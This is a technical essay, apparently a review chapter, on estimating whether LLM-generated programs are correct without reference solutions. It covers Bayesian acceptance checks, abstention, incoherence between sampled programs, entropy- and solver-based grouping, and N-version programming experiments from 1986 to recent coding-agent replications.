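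The failures are partly predictable. On templates that a model mostly solved, the original study found that errors often involved ranges that start at 0, or whose ends are equal or one apart, so a user can be more suspicious of such cases. On most templates, however, it found no pattern in the values that led to errors.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones probably fail on fewer variants. Honarvar and colleagues do not expect their specific findings to hold for other models. The questions are also artificial, since a programmer would normally pass a number like 56 as an argument instead of fixing it in the request. But the results show that a high success rate, even on near-copies of a task, does not guarantee success on the task itself.

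### What a check has to add

To learn something about the program itself, the user needs a check that is more likely to accept a correct program than a wrong one. Let *p* be the prior probability that a program is correct, *d* the check's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. A share *p* of the model's programs are correct, and the check accepts 1 − *f* of those. A share 1 − *p* are wrong, and it accepts 1 − *d* of those. By Bayes' theorem, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

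p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

A check that detects two thirds of wrong programs and raises no false alarms has *d* = 2/3 and *f* = 0. If *p* = 0.9, then out of 1,000 programs it accepts all 900 correct ones and about 33 of the 100 wrong ones, so the share of correct programs rises from 0.9 overall to 0.964 among those accepted. If *p* = 0.5, the same check accepts all 500 correct programs and about 167 of the 500 wrong ones, so the share among those accepted is 0.75.

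If the check also rejects a third of the correct programs, then *f* = 1/3. With *p* = 0.9, it accepts 600 correct programs and the same 33 wrong ones, so the share of accepted programs that are correct falls to 0.947. It rejects 300 correct programs and 67 wrong ones, so about four in five of the rejected programs are correct.

The table adds the highest and lowest of the scores from *The Capability Frontier* as priors, and keeps *d* at 2/3.

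| Prior *p* | Correct among accepted, *f* = 0 | Correct among accepted, *f* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 97.4% (HumanEval-X, Python) | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 35.8% (BigCodeBench) | 62.6% | 52.7% |

The prior affects this estimate far more than the false alarms do. Someone who takes the prior from HumanEval-X for a task more like those in BigCodeBench will expect about one accepted program in 100 to be wrong, when the true figure is more than one in three.

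The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), which is 3 for the first check and 2 for the second. A check that rejects programs at random has *d* = *f*, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Raising the probability of correctness from 90% to 99% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11. Without false alarms, that requires a detection rate of 91%. Reaching 99% from a starting probability of 50% requires a detection rate of 99%.

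The value of 2/3 is close to the detection rates reported in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested a check that samples ten programs per task and compares their outputs. The check flagged 69% of the MBPP tasks on which the models made errors, and 66% of those in HumanEval. The paper reports no false positives, because programs that are all correct give the same outputs.

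Both results count tasks, but the formula requires rates for programs. If nine of the ten programs are correct and one is wrong, the check correctly flags the task, but a user who then discards the program they were given will usually discard a correct one. So the false-alarm rate for programs can be well above zero. The value of 1/3 is only an illustration, since the true rate depends on how often the same task has both correct and wrong programs.

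The formula also gives an average, taken over accepted programs. This average is more informative than the benchmark score because it takes into account a check run on the particular program. But researchers can measure *d* and *f* only on tasks where they know which programs are correct, so the user must again assume that the new task resembles those.

### Abstention

When a check rejects a program, the user can ask for another, although repeated sampling against the same check brings other problems. The user can also abstain, which means delivering no program. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived the best rules for weighing the harm of an error against the harm of a refusal. If a wrong program is ten times as bad as no program, delivering one is worthwhile only when the chance that it is wrong is below one in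 ten. A prior probability of 0.9 that the program is correct puts the user exactly at that limit before running any check.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. With a prior of 0.9, the check without false alarms has a coverage of 93.3% and a risk of 3.6%. The check that rejects a third of correct programs has a lower coverage, 63.3%, and a higher risk, 5.3%.

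Considering only risk or only coverage can be misleading. Suppose that ten of 100 programs are wrong and the system withholds 50 of the 100 at random. The number of wrong programs reaching users falls from ten to about five, but one in ten delivered programs is still wrong. A fair way to compare two methods is therefore to measure their risk at the same coverage. Another is to plot risk against coverage for every threshold and measure the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better.

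A stricter threshold for accepting programs usually lets fewer wrong ones through but rejects more correct ones. Tambon and Papadakis, for example, have a model judge a program's outputs on several inputs, and accept the program if the model approves a large enough share of them. Raising that share has both effects. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) instead gives each program an uncertainty score. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.73% of the tasks at the first attempt. A random wrong program from that model had a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one about 82.5% of the time. With that much overlap, a threshold strict enough to stop nearly all the wrong programs would also stop many correct ones.

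*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule, with a statistical guarantee, that aims to refuse a task when the probability that three sampled programs are all wrong exceeds a tolerance, which the researchers set at 0.2. For a new task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases. In one version of the rule, the system groups the programs by their outputs and refuses the task if no group is large enough. The researchers choose the required size beforehand, using calibration tasks with trusted tests. With the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, the rule had to refuse about 30% of the tasks to stay within the tolerance. A rule based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, had to refuse more than 80%.

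The 20% tolerance applies to the chance that all three programs are wrong, not the chance that a given program is wrong. If each program is wrong with probability 0.58, independently of the others, all three are wrong with probability 0.195, so the rule should accept the task even though most programs for it are wrong. The guarantee also concerns an average in which a refused task counts as zero risk, so a rule that refused everything would satisfy it. For Qwen on MBPP, even the best version was right about only 48.94% of the tasks it refused.

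The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested this by calibrating on MBPP and applying the rule to HumanEval, and they report no significant decline. That seems fair for three of their four models, but for Qwen the share of justified refusals under one version fell from 73.33% to 40.63%. Both benchmarks consist of short Python functions, so switching to a company's own code would be a much bigger change than switching between them.

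### When a reference does exist

Contrary to the assumption so far, users in much professional work already have a program to compare the new one with. Someone who asks a model to translate a program into another language, refactor it (reorganise the code without changing what it does) or optimise it (make it faster) can use the old program as the reference solution and run both versions on as many inputs as they like.

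If the old and new versions agree on 300,000 inputs drawn at random from a company's records, then by the rule from the first section, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 100,000 inputs of that kind. A benchmark score can't support such a claim about an individual program.

The comparison shows that the new program behaves like the old one, including any bugs. This is usually what the user wants in refactoring, but translation and optimisation can require some judgment. In C, dividing −7 by 2 as whole numbers gives −3, but Python's whole-number division gives −4, so a line-by-line translation can change the results. The comparison will show this if the inputs include negative numbers. An optimised program that adds decimal numbers in a different order may give a result that differs from the original's in the last digit, so somebody has to decide how much difference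 to allow.

When a change is meant to alter only part of a program, existing regression tests can check the rest. A project keeps these tests from earlier work and reruns them after each change. Wang and colleagues ran such tests on patches that SWE-bench had accepted and found real errors. Tambon and Papadakis also acknowledge that methods with a trusted oracle are highly precise, but they object that the user usually doesn't have one.

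When someone asks for a new feature, the old version of the program gives the wrong answer wherever the new one should differ, and no regression test describes the feature. SWE-bench can judge such changes only because a developer had already made them and written tests to match. A user who compares the two versions will see both intended and accidental differences, and will need the specification to tell them apart.

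The old program may still help a little. Suppose a user has a correct program for task 58, which returns the elements common to two lists, and asks a model to change it to return the elements found in only one of the lists. The two programs' outputs should then share no elements, and the user can check this automatically on any number of inputs. However, a program that always returned an empty list would also pass this check.

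## Comparing several programs written for the same task

A user who has only a description of the task can ask the model for a second program and run both on the same inputs. If the outputs differ on any valid input, at least one program is normally wrong. This is the pseudo-oracle from the first section, but a person used to have to write the second program, and a model can now write it for a fraction of a cent.

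Valentin and colleagues used this comparison to define a measure called incoherence and proved how it relates to a model's error rate. Other researchers group programs that behave alike, then use the groups to pick a program or to decide whether to deliver one.

### Error and incoherence

For a given task, Valentin and colleagues treat the model as a source of random programs. Let Π be one such program, *X* a random input from a distribution that represents expected use, and *f* the function that a correct program computes. The pointwise error is the probability that the program gives the wrong output:

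E = P(Π(X) ≠ f(X))

Incoherence is the probability that two independently sampled programs, Π₁ and Π₂, give different outputs on the same input:

I = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X))

Measuring E requires the correct outputs, but measuring I only requires running the programs. E is also more lenient than a benchmark score. If every program fails on one input in a thousand, E is only 0.001, even though no program is fully correct.

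The theorem I ≤ 2E connects the two. If Π₁ and Π₂ give different outputs on *X*, the outputs cannot both equal *f(X)*, so at least one program is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, which is E + E.

Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability 0.7, one wrong program with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1, and that the three give different outputs on every input. The error is 0.3. Two samples agree only if they are the same program, which happens with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the incoherence is 0.46. A user who knew only the incoherence could conclude that the error is at least half of it, or 0.23.

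Because the samples are independent, we can get a slightly better bound. If a fraction *e* of programs fail on some input, two samples are both correct there with probability (1 − *e*)², and then they agree, so they disagree with probability at most 1 − (1 − *e*)². Averaging over inputs gives I ≤ 1 − (1 − E)², because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. In the example, this raises the lower bound on the error from 0.23 to about 0.27.

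Neither inequality puts an upper limit on the error. If every sample contains the same mistake and gives the wrong output on every input, E is 1 and I is 0.

### What it takes to measure incoherence

Valentin and colleagues show that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, rounded up, are enough to estimate I to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Each sample consists of two new programs and one input. When ε and δ are both 0.05, one task requires 738 samples, or 1,476 programs. At the prices they paid for GPT-4o, these programs would cost about three dollars.

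Checking only whether the programs disagree at all takes fewer samples. One disagreement proves that I is above zero. If ln δ/ln(1 − ε) samples, again rounded up, show no disagreement, then I is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 299 samples. The calculation is the same as for the rule in the first section, which divides three by the failure rate to get the number of tests.

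Even 598 programs per task would be too many for a large experiment, so the team drew a fixed set of *m* programs for each task, usually ten, and reused them for every comparison. Testing these programs on more inputs gives a better estimate of how much they disagree, but it doesn't provide information about other programs the model might have written. If the model writes a particular wrong program one time in ten, a set of ten will miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the other nine programs all behave like the first, the user can say with 95% confidence only that the next program has less than a 28% chance of behaving differently.

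### The experiment

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies on HumanEval and on 426 hand-checked tasks from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. They generated 1,000 inputs per task by altering the benchmark's test inputs, much as EvalPlus does. For each input, they compared the outputs of two of the ten programs, picked at random. They measured the error separately by comparing a random program with the reference solution.

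This procedure uses the programs rather inefficiently. The two random picks are the same program one time in ten, which lowers the measured incoherence by a tenth on average. If one program differs from the other nine, the procedure compares it with one of them on only about 180 of the 1,000 inputs. Running all ten programs on every input would be more thorough and need no extra requests to the model.

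As the previous section reported, the check flagged about two thirds of the tasks with errors, averaged over the models. On tasks where it found no disagreement between the programs, on average about 5% of outputs still differed from the reference on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks.

The number of programs mattered a great deal. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

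| Programs per task | Detection rate (tasks), HumanEval | Detection rate (tasks), MBPP | Cost for all of MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 40% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 58% | 64% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 70% | 72% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 83% | 77% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 82% | 81% | $43.95 |

Comparison with a single extra program detected a third or more of the tasks with errors, and using more than 25 brought little further improvement. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 helped much less than adding programs, increasing detection from 66% to 72% on HumanEval and from 68% to 74% on MBPP.

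### Models that repeat their mistakes

The published averages hide large differences between models. The paper's main text compares three of them and finds little difference in detection, but the extended version by Valentin and colleagues lists all 16. These are some of the HumanEval results:

| Model | Mean error | Mean incoherence | Detection rate (tasks) | Mean error at zero incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
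| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 0.8% | 28% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 75% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 11.7% | 3.4% | 41% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 92% | 2.6% |

Agreement between programs is very informative for Llama 3 8B, reducing the expected error from 21.4% to 2.6%. It is almost worthless for Claude 4 Opus, whose error is 6.3% overall and 6.0% when the programs agree. The check can work on strong models, though. DeepSeek R1 has a detection rate of 75%, and its error on HumanEval is nearly as low as that of the two Claude models, which had the lowest of the 16. The check's usefulness depends on whether a model makes the same mistake each time, and these models, all from 2025 or earlier, differ widely in that.

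The figures for Claude 4 Opus also show how much it can matter that these rates count tasks rather than programs. The check flags only tasks with errors, and it flagged 30% of those, so it passed at least 70% of all tasks. The mean error on the tasks it passed was 6.0%, so they contributed at least 4.2 percentage points of the overall 6.3%. At least two thirds of this model's wrong outputs therefore came from tasks on which the check found nothing.

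### Temperature and the ranking of models

Valentin and colleagues also propose using incoherence to rank models without reference solutions. They ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any error, and then by the share with any incoherence. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP, where 1 means the same order. They conclude that an evaluation based on incoherence can reliably replace one based on an oracle.

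This result depends on counting tasks. If we instead rank the models by average error and average incoherence, using the figures in Valentin and colleagues' extended version, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.88 on HumanEval but 0.57 on MBPP. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick has the third-lowest incoherence but the eleventh-lowest error, while DeepSeek-V3 has the second-lowest error but the tenth-lowest incoherence.

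The measure would also be easy to manipulate. A low temperature makes the programs more alike, so lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0.2 cut the detection rate from 76% to 56% on HumanEval and from 81% to 54% on MBPP. A model that always returned the same program for a given task would have zero incoherence and rank first, however bad its programs were. All 16 models ran at the same temperature, but as the table shows, their programs did not vary equally. Incoherence seems safer for comparing versions of a task with one model at a fixed temperature than for a public ranking that companies would want to win.

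### When correct programs disagree

The paper reports no false positives, but this follows from the definitions, because whenever two programs differ on an input, at least one must differ from the reference. A program can differ from the reference without being wrong.

If task 58 did not require its output to be sorted, one correct program might return the common elements in the order of the first list and another in the order of the second. If the model wrote each version half the time, the incoherence would be 0.5 on inputs where the two orders differ, even though every program was correct. The theorem would still hold, because it defines error as disagreement with a single function *f*, which can match only one of the two versions, but that error would no longer measure whether the programs are correct. The same problem arises when a task asks for any shortest route through a network,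 and when programs are compared on inputs that the specification does not allow.

Comparing programs can fail to reveal that a description is vague. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models often settle on one wrong reading of a vague description, so the programs agree but are wrong. The next section examines such shared mistakes. A vague description can also make correct programs disagree, because they may reflect different readings.

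He and colleagues ran into the problem of multiple valid outputs on BigCodeBench, whose tasks include random operations and side effects. They grouped programs by which conditions from the specification each one satisfied, because comparing exact outputs would have separated valid programs from each other. This works only if somebody can state such conditions, and the resulting scores distinguished correct programs from wrong ones less well than on simpler benchmarks.

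### Grouping programs by what they do

Disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong. With more programs, the user can group those that behave alike and choose from the largest group. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming competitions, did this on a large scale. According to Richter and Papadakis, it ran its programs on generated inputs, grouped the programs that produced the same outputs, and picked candidates from the largest groups. It needed no expected outputs for these inputs. CodeT, a later method, adds tests that the model writes.

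Voting works well when correct programs are common and the mistakes vary. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, choosing from the largest group among ten programs gives a correct one about 96% of the time, compared with 70% for a single program. But if the correct program has probability 0.3 and one wrong program has probability 0.7, voting lowers the chance of a correct choice from 30% to about 10%. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes such a case from a competition benchmark, where the most common behaviour was an error and voting discarded a correct program.

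A system can also compute an uncertainty score from the groups and abstain when the score is high. He et al. propose two such scores. Let *pᵢ* be the share of programs in group *i*, and *dᵢⱼ* the share of inputs on which groups *i* and *j* give different outputs, with some adjustments for crashes. The first score, semantic distance entropy, is the sum of *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ* over all pairs of groups. The second is specific to the program that the user would receive. If that program is in group *c*, the score is the sum of *pᵢd꜀ᵢ* over the other groups, which is the average rate at which the model's programs disagree with it.

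This second score is a partial judgement of the program rather than the task. In the earlier example, the incoherence is 0.46 whichever program the user has, but the second score is 0.3 for the correct program and 0.8 and 0.9 for the two wrong ones. Like voting, it fails when the majority program is wrong, because that program would get the low score.

A common measure of such scores is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On LiveCodeBench, He and colleagues report 0.79 to 0.83 for their first score and 0.81 to 0.84 for their second, but only 0.53 to 0.69 for incoherence.

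That comparison probably understates how well incoherence performs. When no program crashes, the first score is exactly half the incoherence of the sampled programs, so the two should rank tasks identically. The difference must come from how the team computed incoherence, which they describe as a yes-or-no comparison, or from how they treated crashes. They also used only ten inputs per task, so if they compared one random pair of programs per input, as in the original procedure, each estimate would rest on ten comparisons and be very noisy.

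### Searching for a difference with a solver

Programs that agree on every test input may still differ on other inputs. Suppose a task asks how many passengers are older than 60, and one program counts ages above 60 while another counts ages of 60 and above. Their results differ only when a passenger is exactly 60, and a random two-digit age would be 60 only once in a hundred times.

Symbolic execution can find such an input directly. It runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and records the conditions that lead to each branch. A solver then searches for values that satisfy those conditions and make the two programs return different results. In this case it would find 60. Determining whether any two programs ever differ is undecidable in general, so the tools stop after a time limit.

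Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used this method to group five programs per task. In their example, the passenger task, a single string contains each passenger's phone number, gender, age and seat. Three programs by GPT-3.5 all read the age from the right place, and the method put them in one group. Three programs by CodeGen, an older open model, each read different digits of the phone number, and the method put them in three separate groups.

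Sharma and David treated two programs as equivalent if the solver found no difference between them within ten seconds. This biases the method towards agreement, especially on long programs with many branches. Their uncertainty score is the sum of −log *p* over the groups of equivalent programs, where *p* is each group's probability. The score is zero when all the programs are in one group and grows quickly when there are several small groups.

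For GPT-3.5 on easy LiveCodeBench tasks, the correlation between this score and the share of tests passed was −0.56 when programs were weighted by the model's own length-adjusted probabilities, and −0.51 when they were weighted equally. Correlations of that size account for between a quarter and a third of the variation. For CodeGen the correlations were weaker, at −0.24 and −0.31 respectively. Comparing the programs was a better guide to correctness than the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to its top program, which had a correlation of 0.17 with correctness.

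Sharma and David classified about 80% of GPT-3.5's answers correctly by applying a threshold to the score. They report that 0.01% of the answers were false acceptances, but that can't be right, because the dataset has 831 tasks and a single false acceptance would be at least 0.12%. The other percentages in their table add up better if the true figure is 1%. False rejections were much more common, at 17.5% to 20.3% of the answers.

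*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to choose a program. The method first discards any program that fails the examples in the task description. It then compares each remaining program with one representative of each existing group, starting with the largest. The program joins the first group for which the solver finds no difference, or starts a new group if none matches. The final answer is the representative of the largest group.

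One task asks for the largest product of a non-empty selection of numbers from a list. All ten programs passed the examples. The solver found that, for the list [0, 0, −1], the first program returned 0, which is correct, and the second returned 1, as it would if it had selected no numbers. The ten programs ended up in four groups, and the largest contained seven programs, all correct.

Averaged over seven models with ten programs per task, the method raised accuracy from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. A perfect selector would have reached about 87% and 70%, so the method achieved roughly 60% of the possible gain on each. Much of this gain came from the initial filter, which uses the examples. Without the filter, accuracy was 4.4 points lower on HumanEval+ and 4.0 points lower on LiveCodeBench, so comparing the programs with each other contributed about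 2.8 and 4.2 points. The examples are test cases with known answers, which makes them a small oracle that a user may not have.

Cho and colleagues also found that the largest group was misleading in 5.63% of tasks with at least two correct programs. In these cases, either the group was mostly wrong or its representative was wrong even though the group contained a correct program. This rate excludes tasks with one correct program or none, on which the largest group is very likely to be wrong.

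Inputs outside the specification also led to wrong decisions about whether two programs were equivalent. Many LiveCodeBench descriptions state limits, such as lists of at most 13 numbers. When the software passed those limits to the solver, the share of correct decisions rose from 72% to 87%. The accuracy of the final choice barely changed, because correct programs usually formed the largest group even without the limits.

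### Functional entropy

Both solver-based methods use a tool for Python, and running programs requires a safe environment and all their dependencies. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs, and forms the groups from its answers without using a solver or running the programs.

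The idea comes from semantic entropy, a method for detecting made-up answers in ordinary prose. A model answers a question several times, and a text-entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another, groups the answers that mean the same thing. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" go in the same group. If the answers fall into many groups, they are probably made up.

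Entailment models fail on code because they usually put all the programs for a task in one group. Bouchard and colleagues found that a standard entailment model produced a single group for more than 80% of Python and SQL tasks, whether or not the programs did the same thing. The uncertainty score for those tasks was therefore zero even when programs were incorrect. On Python, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53 for four of the five models they tested. The three CodeGen programs for the passenger task suggest why. Their text is identical except for the two numbers that select the digits, and a model trained to compare the meaning of sentences may not treat that difference as decisive. Sharma and David had also tried the original text-based method, and found a correlation of only −0.04 with correctness on the easy tasks for GPT-3.5.

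Functional entropy uses the same formula but forms the groups differently. If *P* is the share of programs in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*P* ln *P* over all groups. For ten programs that split seven, two and one, this is 0.80. The maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, when each program is in its own group. Dividing 0.80 by 2.30 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.65. As with incoherence, this value is the same whether the seven programs are correct or all contain the same error.

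Bouchard and colleagues sampled ten programs in addition to the original answer for each of 1,711 tasks. The AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 on Python, 0.63 to 0.70 on Java and 0.67 to 0.84 on SQL. Five extra programs gave nearly the same results as ten. For GPT-4o on Python, the ten extra programs cost 3.6 cents per task, and judging them cost 0.2 to 1 cent.

To check the model's decisions, the team ran the Python programs from 444 of the tasks. In 96% of the groups with more than one member, all the programs gave identical outputs on the test inputs. The model more often made the opposite mistake, separating between 10% and 18% of programs from others with the same outputs. For SQL this figure was as high as 45%, but the team could compare only whether the queries passed or failed, so some of those separations may have been right. Separating equivalent programs makes a system too cautious, while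 merging different ones makes it overconfident.

The wording of the request could lead the model to group programs that aren't equivalent. For Python and Java, the request includes an instruction to treat programs as equivalent if they have "minor variations in edge case handling". Those variations are often the errors a user most needs to find, because ordinary inputs don't expose them. A model that followed this instruction might well group ChatGPT's program for task 58, whose output is unsorted, with the correct ones, whereas running them on the lists [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] would separate them. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the programs whenever good tests and a reliable environment are available, and using functional entropy when they are not, for example when a query needs a private database.

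## When independently generated programs share the same mistake

If two programs give the same output, either both are right or both are wrong in the same way. Their agreement is good evidence of correctness only if shared errors are rare. Engineers argued about how rare they are long before language models could write programs. In the 1980s, some proposed testing safety-critical software by writing it twice, running both versions on many inputs, and treating every output they agreed on as correct.

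N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, was based on the same hope. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system takes a vote among their outputs. If three versions each fail on a fraction *p* of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.001, this is about three in a million, so the vote would be far more reliable than a single version, which fails on one input in a thousand.

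### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

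Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same fault from all of them. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted "gold" program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

If program *i* has failure rate *pᵢ* and the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). The probability that exactly one fails is the sum, over all programs, of *pᵢ* times the product of the other programs' terms. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail, and multiplying the result by the number of inputs gives the expected number of inputs with joint failures. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts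 this number at 127. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, and eight programs failed at once on two of them.

About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, some students calculated the angle at one of the points and checked whether it was zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many joint failures came instead from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs.

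### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written separately need not fail separately. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programmers picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

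E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail on the same input would be (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. Any variation in difficulty therefore produces extra joint failures, even if the programmers never communicate.

In the model, the programs are independent draws from one population. This was an idealisation for programs written by students, but it describes repeated samples from a language model very well. θ(*x*) is then the probability that the language model writes a program that fails on *x*.

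The variation in θ also determines whether voting helps. In all four cases below, a single program fails on 10% of inputs.

| How the failures are spread | One program | Three, voting | Five, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of programs fail on every input | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% fail on half of the inputs | 10% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 60% fail on a sixth of the inputs | 10% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| All fail on a tenth of the inputs | 10% | 10% | 10% |

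Only the first row satisfies independence. In the second row, voting still helps, though less. In the third row, most programs fail on the hard inputs, so voting does harm, and adding programs increases the harm. In the last row, all the programs may agree on every input, so comparing them would reveal nothing.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models across five agent systems and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests against a reference solution and were then run on a million random inputs.

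At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for one program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups never failed.

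The table compares the two experiments. The figures for 1986 triples, for triples under independence and in the last row are calculated from the published counts.

| Per million inputs | 27 student programs (1986) | 48 agent programs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures, one program | 702 | 387 |
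| Average failures, three voting | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Chance that another program fails where one has failed | 1.8% | 15% |

The agents' programs were individually better than the students', although The Shape of Code points out that human programmers in later experiments also had lower error rates than the students. But voting reduced the students' failures by a factor of 19 and the agents' by a factor of only three. The usual measure, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures, obscures this because it is about ten for the students and under four for the agents. One very poor agent program, with 10,469 failures, lowered the agents' ratio by raising the expected number.

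The published totals match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on a different ten. A group of three then fails whenever it includes at least two of the 18, as 5,406 groups do. The other pair causes 46 more groups to fail, leaving the 11,844 that never failed. Groups of five from the same pool would still average about 111 failures, because more than a third of the programs fail on the same inputs.

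Most of the shared failures came from a geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

Much of the average gain from voting also comes from the one very poor program, which accounts for more than half of all the failures by single programs. Without it, the average number of failures would be 173 for one program and 123 for three voting together, a much smaller improvement than in the headline figures.

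The agents' results also depended on an oracle. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 had not produced the required file and five crashed immediately, which a user would notice without a reference solution. The other four ran but gave wrong answers. Rejecting them took a reference solution, so a user without one would have had to include them in the vote. Two hundred random tests have about an 87% chance of rejecting a program that fails on 1% of inputs, but only about an 8% chance of rejecting one that fails on 419 inputs in a million. The screening therefore removed programs with conspicuous errors but left in nearly all of those with the rare shared error.

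### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

A single specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about language models, and versions of the anti-missile program may be unusually likely to fail together. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the program combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition doesn't show when another is true. Errors in different versions therefore tend to be hidden or exposed on the same inputs, which makes failures coincide.

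Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a much broader experiment, with 12 models, 224 contest problems, five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, so this experiment also relied on an oracle. A vote counted as successful if its output was right on every remaining test for the problem. By that standard, reliability was 0.88 for the average program, 0.90 for three programs voting and 0.91 for five.

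Such a small gain could mean that the programs shared their errors, or that there was little room for improvement. To separate the two, Nogueira and colleagues calculate redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

Suppose that three programs each fail one of 30 tests. None is fully correct, so their average reliability is 0. If failures fell on the tests at random, two programs would rarely fail the same one, and the vote would pass all 30 tests with probability 0.91. If all three programs fail the same test, voting gains nothing and the effectiveness is 0. If they fail three different tests, the vote passes all 30, and the effectiveness is 1/0.91, about 1.1. Because the values for single groups vary so much, the researchers add up the gains over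 many groups before dividing.

The effectiveness of voting was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so voting achieved less than half of the gain that independence would allow. An effectiveness of 0.44 and a rise from 0.88 to 0.91 imply that five independent programs would have reached roughly 0.95.

This is compatible with the agents' success at avoiding failures. Voting helps on any input where fewer than half of the programs are likely to fail, but failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Knight and Leveson objected to predicting the reliability of voting by multiplying failure rates, but they did not claim that voting was useless.

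### Mixing models

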